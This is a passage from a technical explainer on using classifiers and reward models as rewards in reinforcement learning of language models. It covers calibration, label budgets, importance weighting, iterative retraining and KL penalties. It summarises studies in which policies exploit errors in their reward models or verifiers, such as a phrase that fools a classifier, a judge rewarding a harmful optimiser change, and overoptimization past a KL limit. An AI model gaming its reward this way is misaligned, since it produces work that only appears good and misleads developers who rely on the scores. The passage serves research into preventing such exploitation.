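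For comparison, they trained another policy with a "softmax judge", which was the original Qwen model without the added layer. They computed its score from the probabilities it assigned to the letters of the two options, and calibrated that score with a separate Platt fit on the same 1,024 answers. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems.

| Reward | Accuracy after training |
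|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Softmax judge | 75.5% |
| FuturixAI's judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

Training the policy on the judge's rewards worked about as well as training it on the answer key. Random rewards barely helped, so the gain from the judge does not seem to be the kind that random rewards produced in a related Qwen model. But each condition had only one seed, and the difference between the two judges is not statistically significant (p = 0.16). Two evaluations of the same checkpoint differed by almost a point.

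The difference in calibration was clearer. On the policy's own 25,600 training answers, the ECE was 0.074 for FuturixAI's judge and 0.141 for the softmax judge. FuturixAI's judge also ranked the answers slightly better. When only one of eight answers to a problem was correct, it put that answer first 59.3% of the time, against 52.3% for the softmax judge. Better ranking could help only in groups with both right and wrong answers, and 57% of the groups were entirely right or entirely wrong.

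The experiment doesn't show that calibration improved the policy, because no run used the judge's raw score. Calibration changed the scores only modestly (0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 became 0.06, 0.36 and 0.85), so a policy trained on the raw scores might have done just as well.

The fit looks like a base-rate correction. Of the labelled answers, 36% were correct, so the log-odds of a correct answer are log(0.36/0.64) = −0.575, close to the fitted *b*. The fitted *a* is close to 1. Platt scaling would produce this fit for a judge that behaved as if right and wrong answers were equally common.

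### Why the fit failed on hard problems

Agnihotri and Kapoor also trained policies for 50 steps on only the 1,758 problems that the untrained model had solved at most three times in eight attempts. Accuracy on MATH500 reached 74.1% with the judge as reward and 75.3% with the answer key, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). The judge was now overconfident, giving the policy's answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct when only 17% were.

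On the full training set, the judge had been slightly underconfident. A wrong base rate can explain both this and its overconfidence on hard problems. The scores were fitted at a base rate of 36%. The policy solved well over 36% of the full set, so the scores there were too low, and it solved far fewer of the hard problems, so the scores there were too high. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose refitting on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems, but they haven't tested this.

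Refitting would lower the average score, but it probably wouldn't help the policy tell right answers from wrong ones. Right answers earned an average reward of 0.73 in this run, and wrong ones 0.41. These figures are not averages of the judge's probability, since 0.17 × 0.73 + 0.83 × 0.41 is 0.46, not 0.28. The reward in this run included partial credit for the share of an answer's steps that came before the first error:

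r = s + (1 − s)·0.5·(share of steps before the first error).

For failed answers to these problems, that share averaged 0.51, so a reward of 0.41 implies a probability of about 0.21. For the overall average to be 0.28, the probability for right answers must then be about 0.63. Moving the base rate from 36% to 17% multiplies the odds by (17/83)/(36/64), or 0.36.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
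|---|---|---|---|
| Reported reward, with partial credit | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Estimated probability | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Estimated probability, corrected to 17% | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.29 |

These estimates are rough because correcting an average can give a different result from averaging corrected scores. But the corrected values average 0.14, much closer to the true 17%, and the gap narrows. Correcting the reported rewards directly would change 0.73 and 0.41 to about 0.50 and 0.20, which doesn't widen the gap either.

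For any calibrated score, the gap between the average for right answers and the average for wrong ones is

Var(s) / (q(1 − q)),

where q is the share of right answers. This is the share of the variation in the labels that the score explains, and it reaches 1 only if the score separates the two groups perfectly. (The gap always equals Cov(s, c)/Var(c), and calibration makes Cov(s, c) equal to Var(s).) A developer who wants larger rewards can multiply them by a constant, which has the same effect as lowering β, but only a better judge can separate the answers better.

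At a threshold of 0.5, the judge accepted 65% of the right answers to hard problems and 9% to 10% of the wrong ones. Since only 17% of the answers were right, about two in five of those it accepted were wrong. Recalibration would move the threshold so that the judge would accept fewer wrong answers but also reject more right ones.

### Using the fit on other tasks

Agnihotri and Kapoor also applied the mathematics fit to four other tasks, with 1,024 labelled answers for each. MMLU-Pro and GPQA contain exam questions, and those in GPQA are graduate-level science. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and MBPP+ contains short Python problems. The table gives the ECE before and after applying the fit and, where reported, the result of a new fit on 100 labels from the task itself.

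| Task | Answers correct | FuturixAI's judge, raw | Mathematics fit | New fit, 100 labels | Softmax judge, raw | Mathematics fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 36% | 0.084 | 0.048 | – | 0.133 | 0.062 |
| MMLU-Pro | 48% | 0.096 | 0.074 | – | 0.094 | 0.115 |
| IFEval | 50% | 0.086 | 0.075 | – | 0.199 | 0.300 |
| GPQA | 39% | 0.118 | 0.088 | 0.075 | 0.100 | 0.110 |
| MBPP+ | 60% | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.090 | 0.211 | 0.233 |

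The fit helped FuturixAI's judge on every task but made the softmax judge worse on all four new ones. A developer therefore can't assume that a fit will carry over, even between judges built on the same model.

The base rate doesn't explain the errors on code. With 60% of programs correct, a base-rate correction would raise the judge's scores, but the judge was already overconfident. Of the programs it scored above 0.9, only 74% were correct, compared with 87% to 94% of answers scored that high on MATH, MMLU-Pro and IFEval. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest that a model can't identify the unusual inputs that will make a program fail if it reads the code without running it. If so, labels from the task can correct the judge's average confidence, but they can't identify those inputs.

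The same limit appears when judges look for errors in individual steps of a solution. Recalibrating on labels from 100 solutions reduced the softmax judge's ECE from 0.211 to 0.015, but a random correct step still outscored a random incorrect one 94% of the time. Each solution had about five labelled steps, so the fit used about 500 labels.

### Testing the fit on a new policy

Landesberg and Narayan propose a mean transport test to check whether a fitted curve still works for a new policy. The developer labels a random sample of the policy's output and subtracts the recalibrated score from each label. The average difference is the *mean residual*, and a one-sample t-test shows whether it differs from zero by more than chance would explain. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per policy. If a policy fails the test, the developer should refit the curve or stop relying on the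 absolute scores.

Suppose the recalibrated scores of 100 answers average 0.70, but only 60 of the answers are right. The mean residual is −0.10. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.40, the standard error of the mean is 0.04. The mean residual is then 2.5 standard errors below zero, and the policy fails the test.

In the chatbot experiment described earlier, the deliberately unhelpful policy failed the check by 0.31, and the other three passed. Landesberg and Narayan ran a second experiment on Python problems, where the true label was whether a program passed its tests. They fitted the curve on GPT-4o's programs, with the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The curve overestimated the pass rate of GPT-4o-mini's own programs by 0.065 (p = 0.006). They warn against letting a model judge itself without such a check.

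The error may have arisen because the judge could hardly tell good programs from bad ones, rather than from self-preference. GPT-4o's programs passed 87.4% of the time and GPT-4o-mini's 80.9%. That 6.5-point difference is exactly the size of the error, so the curve must have given both models about the same average score, as it would with such a judge. Landesberg and Narayan put Youden's index for code at only 0.05. The two policies that passed the test had pass rates within 0.2 points of GPT-4o's, so even a constant score would have passed.

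The test can also miss errors that cancel out. If a curve is 0.10 too high for the highest-scoring half of the texts and 0.10 too low for the rest, the mean residual is zero. Landesberg and Narayan suggest testing each tenth of the score range separately. The top tenth deserves the most attention in reinforcement learning, because training makes high-scoring texts more common.

Fitted curves do particularly badly when the base rate changes. In an experiment where people preferred the first of two chatbot answers 51% of the time, Landesberg and Narayan fitted the curve on data where the share was 30% or 70%. Its estimates were 0.14 too low and 0.14 too high, respectively. Estimates from the formula that uses the TPR and FPR stayed within 0.007 of the correct value on average. When the base rates matched, however, the curve's typical error was 0.009, compared with 0.032 for the formula.

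The formula may therefore be better after a switch to harder prompts, but the curve is safer once the policy has trained on the classifier's score. If a policy fails the test after such training, either its successes have shifted toward different prompts or it has started writing a new kind of text. Checking the residuals for each prompt can help distinguish the two.

### Collecting new labels during training

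A calibration curve that fits at the start of training may not fit later. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a policy that proposed changes to how a small language model is trained. Testing a proposal requires a full training run, so they used another language model, GPT-6 Sol, as a judge to predict the gain from each proposal. Its prompt contained the results of 100 real runs. They updated this judge at intervals and compared it with one they left unchanged.

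*On-policy calibration* tests some of the policy's proposals that the judge rated highest and adds the results to the judge's prompt. This was done after steps 16, 40 and 64 of a 96-step run, bringing the total to 200 real runs. Unlike Platt scaling, which only fits a curve to the judge's scores, this method can change how the judge ranks proposals.

Lin and colleagues extended the run to 128 steps, with a fourth update, to see what happens later in training. They measured how often the judge correctly ranked two proposals for the same task. They also measured how far its predictions exceeded the real gains, scaling the difference to make tasks comparable.

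| | Judge left alone | Judge updated |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly, step 16 | 72% | 61% to 69% throughout |
| Pairs ranked correctly, step 128 | 37% | 61% |
| Overestimate at step 96 | about 2.0 | 0.85 |
| Overestimate at step 128 | not stated | 0.17 |

By the end, the judge without updates ranked pairs less accurately than chance, so training on its rewards pushed the policy in the wrong direction, and no increasing recalibration curve could have corrected that. Part of the difference between the columns comes from the policies, because each judge scored proposals from the policy it had trained. But when Lin and colleagues gave the original judge step-96 proposals from the policy trained with the updated judge, it ranked only 46% of pairs correctly, compared with 61% for the updated judge.

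In one case, the updates made the policy less likely to propose a harmful change to the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights. The original judge predicted a gain of 0.7 to 1.25 from the change, but the real result was a loss of 1.46. Without updates, the change's share of the policy's proposals for that family of models rose from 30% to 79% by step 64. With the real result in the judge's prompt, the share fell to 8%.

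Lin and colleagues also tested which results are worth adding. The figures below are for standard language models that write one token at a time. They are average real gains on tasks the policy had not trained on, in thousandths of a bit per byte of text.

| Source of the second 100 results | Average gain |
|---|---|
| The policy's highest-rated proposals | 17.06 |
| Random records, fixed from the start | 14.76 |
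| The policy's proposals, chosen at random | 10.84 |

Choosing the highest-rated proposals finds the overestimates that training is about to reinforce. It's harder to explain why random proposals from the current policy did worse than records that never changed. Lin and colleagues suggest that some of the random proposals misled the judge, but the result could also reflect variation between runs.

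Selecting texts by score is in principle fine for fitting a curve, because it doesn't change the share of positive texts at a given score. But it distorts the mean residual, so the developer must reweight the labelled texts, as Welbl and colleagues did, before running the transport test.

### How many labels a check needs

The number of labels depends on the smallest error δ worth finding and on the standard deviation σ of the residuals. For a test at the usual 5% level that finds a real error 80% of the time, the developer needs about

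n = (2.8·σ/δ)²

labels. If the scores are close to calibrated, σ is roughly the square root of the Brier score. The Brier score of FuturixAI's judge was 0.077 on the policy's mathematics answers, which gives a σ of 0.28. On answers from other models across all five tasks, it was 0.184 after a fit on 100 labels, which gives 0.43.

| Average error to detect | Labels, σ = 0.28 | Labels, σ = 0.43 |
|---|---|---|
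| 0.10 | 60 | 145 |
| 0.05 | 240 | 580 |
| 0.02 | 1,500 | 3,600 |

A hundred labels would probably reveal an error like the 0.11 on hard problems, but could easily miss the 0.065 error on GPT-4o-mini's programs. Detecting that error would take between 140 and 340 labels. About 250 labels per check is a reasonable starting point for a fairly accurate judge. Four checks during a run would need 1,000 labels, about 4% of the 25,600 answers in Agnihotri and Kapoor's main run.

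The calculation assumes independent labels. Eight answers to the same problem tend to be right or wrong together, so labelling one answer to each of 250 problems is more informative than labelling eight answers to each of 31. Repeated checks also raise the risk of a false alarm. With four tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, so the developer may want a stricter threshold for each test.

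Estimating ECE takes many more labels than estimating the mean residual, because sampling error in each bin always adds to the measured ECE. With ten equally full bins and scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, a perfectly calibrated classifier would have a measured ECE of about 0.10 on 100 labels, 0.04 on 500 and 0.02 on 2,500. Each test used only about 500 answers, so some of the ECE remaining after the 100-label fits for science questions and code is probably noise.

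Fitting the curve takes labels too, and the uncertainty in the fit carries over into any estimate based on it. When Landesberg and Narayan scored 1,000 chatbot answers with a curve fitted on 50 labels, about 90% of the variance in the estimated quality came from the curve. When they treated the curve as exact, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 15% to 52% of the time. Refitting the curve on repeated resamples and correcting for bias raised that to about 95%. On the Python problems, the typical error in an estimated pass rate fell from 0.048 without a fit to 0.039 with 49 labels, 0.033 with 97 and 0.019 with 244.

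Calibration requires many more labelled texts when the label is rare. With a held fixed, the standard error of b for n labelled texts at base rate q is at least 1/√(n·q(1 − q)). A hundred labels at a base rate of 36% give a standard error of at least 0.21. At a base rate of 1%, as for a toxicity classifier scoring a mostly harmless policy, the same precision requires at least 2,300 randomly chosen texts, of which only about 23 would be toxic. Labelling more of the high-scoring texts reduces the number needed, but can miss toxic texts that the classifier scores as harmless.

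## Retraining the classifier for the policy's text

If a classifier still ranks the policy's texts well, a two-parameter fit like the one in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* takes less work than retraining. Otherwise, the developer has to retrain the classifier, either by giving more weight to the most relevant examples in the old corpus or by labelling some of the policy's output.

### Weighting the old examples

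Shimodaira analysed *importance weighting* in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). Let P be the distribution of the labelled texts and Q the distribution of the texts the classifier will score. Each labelled text y then counts in the training loss with weight

w(y) = Q(y) / P(y).

Since P(y)·w(y) = Q(y), the weighted loss on the old texts equals, on average, the ordinary loss on the new ones. This requires covariate shift, meaning that the same text must have the same correct label under P and Q. Every kind of text in Q must also occur in P.

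Shimodaira shows that these weights are the best choice for large samples when the model is too simple to represent the true relation between text and label. Suppose a classifier can only count swear words, which may signal insults on a forum but mostly harmless dialogue in fiction. The best value for each swear word then depends on how much fiction the classifier will score. A model that can represent both patterns does best with equal weights, since unequal ones only add noise. For moderate samples, the best weights lie in between.

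Like class weights, importance weights may have little lasting effect on a large neural network that can separate its training classes. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the weights matter early in training but their effect fades as training continues. Penalising large parameters restored some of the effect, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal values. But neither lets the developer directly set the right amount of weighting.

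### How many examples remain

Suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled comments, and 10 of them contain fictional dialogue. As the policy writes more dialogue, those 10 get more of the weight. The usual measure of what remains is the *effective sample size*,

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²,

which is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise estimate.

| Dialogue in the policy's text | Weight of each dialogue comment | Weight of each other comment | Effective sample size |
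|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.91 | 550 |
| 50% | 50 | 0.51 | 40 |
| 90% | 90 | 0.10 | 12 |

The formula is only a rule of thumb. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, argue that its derivation relies on too many approximations for it to be even a reasonable estimate. One problem is that it does not depend on what the developer wants to measure. In every row of the table, the developer has 10 examples for estimating the error rate on dialogue.

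Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that, under fairly general conditions, accurate estimates need about exp(KL(Q ‖ P)) examples, where the KL divergence is measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). That is about 150 examples at 5 nats, about 22,000 at 10 nats, and almost 500 million at 20 nats.

If the labelled texts came from the reference policy, the weights for the optimal policy are exp(r/β)/Z(x). *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) also makes this connection. In the earlier example with a pass/fail reward and β = 0.5, accepted answers get a weight of 2.48 and rejected ones 0.34, so the effective sample size is still half the original. The divergence in that example is only 0.4 nats, but real policies can move tens or hundreds of nats from the reference.

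### Reweighting a reward model during training

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) applied importance weighting to reward models trained on comparisons.

1. Sample two answers to each prompt from the reference policy π₀, and have a labeller choose the better one.
2. Train a reward model on these pairs, then train the policy π on its rewards, for 100,000 samples in the main experiments.
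3. Give each old pair (y₁, y₂) the weight π(y₁|x)·π(y₂|x) / [π₀(y₁|x)·π₀(y₂|x)]. Both language models can compute these probabilities exactly. The labeller's chance of preferring y₁ is the same under both policies, so it cancels.
4. Retrain the reward model on the same pairs with these weights.
5. Continue training the policy on the new rewards, with the KL penalty now measured from the current policy instead of π₀. Reset PPO's value network and its optimiser.
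6. Repeat from step 3.

They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts and on short chatbot answers. An 8-billion-parameter reward model, instead of human labellers, labelled the pairs (about 278,000 for each policy) and judged the results. The table gives win rates against the datasets' reference answers. DPO, the method from *Direct Preference Optimization*, trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model. "Fixed reward model" means PPO, except for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, where it means GRPO.

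| Policy and task | DPO | Fixed reward model | Retrained once | Retrained twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, chatbot | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

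Only the first row is an average over several seeds. Retraining helped in every row, and it also helped when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the reward model as labeller and judge (57.0% without retraining, 70.4% with it). Retraining added about 19% to the running time.

Most of the gain was achieved without changing the reward model. In a separate single-seed comparison, PPO reached 59.6% and the full method 71.7%. Continuing with the original reward model but moving the starting point of the KL penalty gave 67.5%, about two-thirds of the improvement.

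The weights may not explain the rest either. To reduce their variance, Ackermann and colleagues limited each ratio to at most 10 and then raised it to the power 0.001. Every weight was therefore below 1.003, and even a pair 10⁴³ times less likely under the current policy than under π₀ would have a weight of about 0.91. The retrained reward model thus learned from almost the same data as the first one. In another test, without the limit, powers of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, so stronger weighting brought no clear benefit. None of the reported runs retrained the reward model with equal weights. The remaining gain could come from switching to a second reward model that makes different mistakes, because the policy could then no longer exploit the mistakes of the first.

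Unflattened weights did work in a toy problem where each "answer" was a point on a plane. The policy came close to the optimum in three rounds, while ordinary PPO stalled. Policies overlap far more in a two-dimensional problem than they do in text.

### When the old text has no known probability

Ackermann and colleagues note that their method requires the probability that the original policy would write each labelled answer. An off-the-shelf classifier's corpus has no such policy. Thousands of people wrote the forum comments, so P(y) is unknown. A developer could train a language model on the comments and use its probabilities, but small errors multiply along the text. If the log-probability is off by 0.1 per token in the same direction, the weight of a 100-token comment is wrong by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

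The usual substitute is to estimate the ratio directly. The developer trains a second classifier to tell the policy's texts from the old corpus, using equal numbers of each. If d(y) is its probability that y came from the policy, Bayes' rule gives

w(y) = d(y) / (1 − d(y)).

A comment with d = 0.8 is four times as likely to come from the policy as from the forum, so it gets a weight of 4.

This works only if the two collections overlap. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann found in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) that the estimates become unreliable when the KL divergence exceeds about 20 nats. The classifier can then be almost perfectly accurate while its ratios are badly wrong, because many different ratios separate the samples equally well. In their toy example, the sample size had to grow exponentially for the error to fall linearly.

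*Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) explains the failure with two bell curves of standard deviation 1, centred at m and −m. The true log-ratio is a straight line with slope 2m. With m = 3, the slope is 6 and the KL divergence is 18 nats. If the developer draws 100 points from each curve, there is at least a 76% chance that some threshold separates them perfectly. When one does, logistic regression can always reduce its loss by making the slope steeper, so the estimate grows without limit.

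Text from a language model is often easy to tell from human writing, as Shen and colleagues' detector showed within its training domains. Suppose a detector gives 9,990 of 10,000 forum comments a weight of 0.001. It mistakes the other 10 for the policy's output with 99% confidence, so each gets a weight of 99. The effective sample size is then about 10. Those 10 comments might be the most relevant in the corpus or just advertisements written by bots.

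Rhodes and colleagues address this problem by building a chain of intermediate datasets, estimating the ratio between each pair of neighbours, and multiplying the results. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) objects that each estimator learns only from its own pair of datasets but must then score texts from the two ends of the chain. It proposes a single classifier to distinguish all the datasets at once. Limiting or flattening the weights also makes them more stable, but moves the training data back toward the old corpus.

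If the corpus contains no half-sentences or repeated phrases, even exact weights can't teach the classifier how to score them.

### Selecting similar examples

A simpler approach, which doesn't require probabilities, is to keep only the labelled texts that most resemble the policy's output. Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, tried this with GPT-2 medium and about 75,000 labelled pairs of chatbot answers. The policy answered each pair's prompt, and a second network measured how similar its answer was in style to the two labelled ones. They trained the reward model on the 2,000 closest pairs, ran PPO, and repeated the selection with the updated policy.

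Gemini 1.5 Pro compared the resulting policies with ordinary PPO on 1,000 prompts. The ordinary runs used a reward model trained on either 2,000 random pairs or all 75,000. The table gives the win rates of the policies trained on selected pairs.

| Labelled answer that had to be similar | Against 2,000 pairs, round 1 | Round 2 | Against 75,000 pairs, round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers | 54% | 55% | 38% | 41% |
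| Preferred in half the pairs, rejected in the other half | 50% | 53% | 36% | 55% |
| Rejected answer | 53% | 57% | 37% | 55% |
| Preferred answer | 56% | 59% | 40% | 41% |

Selecting pairs helped a little compared with using the same number of random pairs. Three of the four versions beat random pairs by 3 to 6 points in the first round, with a margin of error of about 3 points. The second round is harder to interpret because the reward model had been trained on up to 4,000 pairs by then. Two versions went on to beat the policy trained with all 75,000 pairs, but the version that did best against 2,000 random pairs lost to that policy. One run of each version isn't enough to tell whether this difference is real.

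The selected pairs changed as the policy changed. Between 51% and 71% of the prompts chosen in the first round were chosen again in the second. A developer with an off-the-shelf toxicity classifier could select forum comments in the same way, but would need to check that selecting by similarity in style also finds the comments that matter for toxicity.

### Labelling the policy's own text

Fresh labels avoid the density problem because the labelled texts come from Q. They can also cover kinds of text that the old corpus lacks. When Casper and colleagues replaced a classifier trained on an existing corpus with one trained on labelled GPT-3 output, their policy produced relevant text instead of insults. But the policy keeps changing, so one set of labels may become outdated.

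Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied four rounds of labelling and retraining in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled the pairs in place of people. They trained a much smaller reward model on these labels and used its rewards to train a 410-million-parameter policy. The KL penalty was very weak (β = 0.0001), so the policy could move more than 200 nats from where it started.

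With only the first round of labels, the policy's true score, as measured by the large reward model, collapsed beyond about 200 nats. With later rounds, the true score stayed positive at that distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some gap between the reward and the true score remained after four rounds.

Wolf and colleagues also compared ways of combining the rounds. Training the reward model on all the labels so far worked best, but by the fourth round it used four times as many labels as training on the latest set alone. A mixture of old and new labels, kept at the size of one round, did slightly better than the latest labels alone. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was no better than using the newest one. Restarting the policy from its original state each round was most reliable, because a policy that had learned to exploit one reward model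 often failed to recover under the next.

Adding new labels to an off-the-shelf classifier's training corpus without reweighting them would hardly change the classifier. The Kaggle toxicity set has 1.56 million comments, so 1,000 labelled policy outputs would make up 0.06% of the data. To give the new texts half the total weight, the developer would have to count each one 1,560 times. The effective sample size would then be about 4,000, and the network might memorise the new texts. Fine-tuning the existing classifier on the new labels, mixed with a few thousand relevant old comments, avoids such extreme weights. The old comments also help the classifier keep detecting kinds of toxicity that the policy has stopped producing but could produce again.

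### Which texts to label

Only random samples directly give the base rate and the average error, so the developer should always label some and keep them for testing. They can be wasteful for retraining, since the classifier will already score most of them correctly.

High-scoring samples are more likely than random ones to include false positives that the policy is about to exploit, which may be why they helped more in the experiment by Lin and colleagues. They rarely include good texts that the classifier rejects, but Egashira and colleagues found that systematic errors of that kind do much less harm. Liu and colleagues recommend tracking texts with unusually high rewards that independent checks don't support. A second classifier can find candidates with little effort.

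A developer can also label the texts the classifier is most uncertain about. To find them, the developer can train several versions of the classifier's last layer and look for texts on which they disagree. If half the versions score a text at 0.05 and half at 0.95, a label will show which half is wrong. This is more useful than choosing texts with scores near 0.5, because those texts may be ambiguous, and another label would then do little to improve the classifier.

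Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, used this idea at Google DeepMind to train a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Their reward model had 100 such versions. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the labeller compared the pair whose predicted outcome varied most across the versions. For a question about the sentiment of a comment, the method selected the pair "positive" and "Neutral" over the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

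With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched a policy trained on 200,000 comparisons of answers from the starting model. Part of the gain came from updating the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons, which did better than the usual approach even without the selection. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro both supplied the labels and scored the results. Asghari and colleagues predict a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons, but that extrapolates far beyond their data.

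Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, also used uncertainty estimates but favoured pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. Their method matched or exceeded the results from fixed datasets with as little as a sixth of the labels. Both experiments used comparisons between texts, and a classifier that scores single texts may benefit less.

### How often to retrain

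Frequent retraining keeps the classifier up to date with the policy's text, but it can destabilise training. Asghari and colleagues found that earlier methods with continuous updates eventually collapsed, and they prevented collapse by adding a small positive constant to every training signal. Ackermann and colleagues got better results from retraining every 100,000 samples than from shorter intervals. They suggest this is because they reset PPO's value network at each retraining, and the network then needs many samples to become accurate again. GRPO has no value network, so it might tolerate shorter intervals.

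A developer can instead collect labels for retraining when checks on a random sample show that the classifier has become worse at ranking responses to the same prompt.

The experiments on iterated training used models as labellers, so they report the number of labels but no prices. At an assumed $0.50 per human comparison, the 20,000 comparisons that Asghari and colleagues needed would cost $10,000, and the 200,000 for the usual method would cost $100,000. Wolf and colleagues' four rounds would cost $2,000, but their model was far smaller.

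Some projects update the reward model without new human labels. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) adjusts it after every policy step using the policy's internal states, and *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) trains it on feedback from the policy's own answers. This saves money, but the feedback can repeat the policy's mistakes. Ackermann and colleagues tested an earlier method that samples ten answers per prompt, groups those with the same meaning, and labels an answer from the largest group as better than one from another group. It did worse than ordinary PPO in three of four comparisons, including 72.8% against 80.5% for Qwen's summaries. If a policy has learned to make an error in most of its answers, this method would label answers with that error as better.

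## Keeping the policy where the classifier is reliable

A developer can restrict the policy to text close to what the classifier already scores accurately, instead of changing the classifier to suit the policy's text. Restricting the policy needs few new labels, but the classifier's existing errors remain, and the policy can't learn good answers outside the permitted range.

### The KL penalty and early stopping

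Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the best-known test of the KL penalty. A 6-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judgment and labelled 100,000 comparisons. Smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from 90% of these, and PPO trained a policy on a proxy's score. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the large model's "gold" score rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

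R(d) = d·(A − B·log d),

where A and B depend on the proxy. The peak is at d = e^(A/B − 1).

Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance. The penalty made the policy settle sooner, much as stopping the run early would. It also raised the proxy score for a given distance, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

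Later results are mixed. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a judge's scores with penalty weights from 0 to 0.1. According to a stronger judge, the policies exploited the training judge in similar ways at every weight. But in Pham and colleagues' experiment, a KL penalty stopped a Qwen model from increasing its copying. A stronger penalty isn't always better. Of Roit and colleagues' two settings, the one with the weaker penalty produced more summaries that people found fully supported.

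The penalty depends on how unlikely a change was under the reference policy, not on how harmful it is. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's answers contain a phrase that fools the classifier. A policy that writes only these answers, in their original proportions, diverges from the reference policy by log 100, or about 4.6 nats. A policy that improves every answer by shifting each of 100 tokens by 0.1 nats diverges by 10 nats. A limit of 5 nats would allow the harmful change and rule out the useful one.

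With early stopping, the developer tracks a held-out measure of quality and keeps the checkpoint where it peaks. The reward is a poor choice for this measure. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a method that holds the proxy's reward near the level at which the gold score had peaked in earlier runs. The reward stayed there, but the gold score kept changing.

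Human labels are a better measure but noisy. With 250 labels per checkpoint and about 70% good answers, the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so a small decline is easy to miss. Choosing the best of many checkpoints also favours those that scored well by chance, so the developer needs fresh labels to estimate the chosen one's quality. Checks need to be frequent, because one of Egashira and colleagues' policies learned to exploit its verifier within about 50 steps. Stopping also ends training on every prompt, including those where the policy is still improving.

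### How far the training data let a policy move

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive how the right KL limit depends on the reward model's training data. With M comparisons and a KL limit of K nats, the largest possible improvement in true quality grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Once the policy has moved about K = log M nats, where M is the number of comparisons, moving it further brings little or no true improvement. Doubling M therefore allows only about 0.69 nats more useful movement.

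They tested the dependence on M with 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They trained smaller reward models on these comparisons and used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest model, the peak improvement followed √log M very closely (R² = 0.992), though log M fitted almost as well (0.990).

The formula's growth rate is more useful than the specific limit it gives in nats. The derivation assumes that a comparison gives no information about answers outside the data, but real reward models generalise. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a policy, and Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves the policy much further than best-of-n selection does for the same improvement.

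### Why a KL limit can fail when errors are heavy-tailed

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL limit can fail completely when errors in the reward have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution.

1. Write the reward as true quality plus an error. If only the error has a heavy tail, extremely high rewards come almost entirely from errors.
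2. Choose a high threshold t. Construct a policy that writes texts with rewards above t in a share c/t of its output, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy.
3. These texts add about t·(c/t) = c or more to the average reward, however high t is.
4. Let P(t) be the reference policy's chance of writing a text with a reward above t. The KL divergence is then about (c/t)·log[(c/t)/P(t)]. With a heavy tail, −log P(t) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks toward zero as t rises.
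5. Nearly all of the output is the same as before, so its average true quality hardly changes.

The table gives the KL divergence for c = 10, first for a heavy tail, P(t) = 1/t³, and then for a light tail, P(t) = e^(−t).

| Threshold t | Share of output above t | Heavy tail, nats | Light tail, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |

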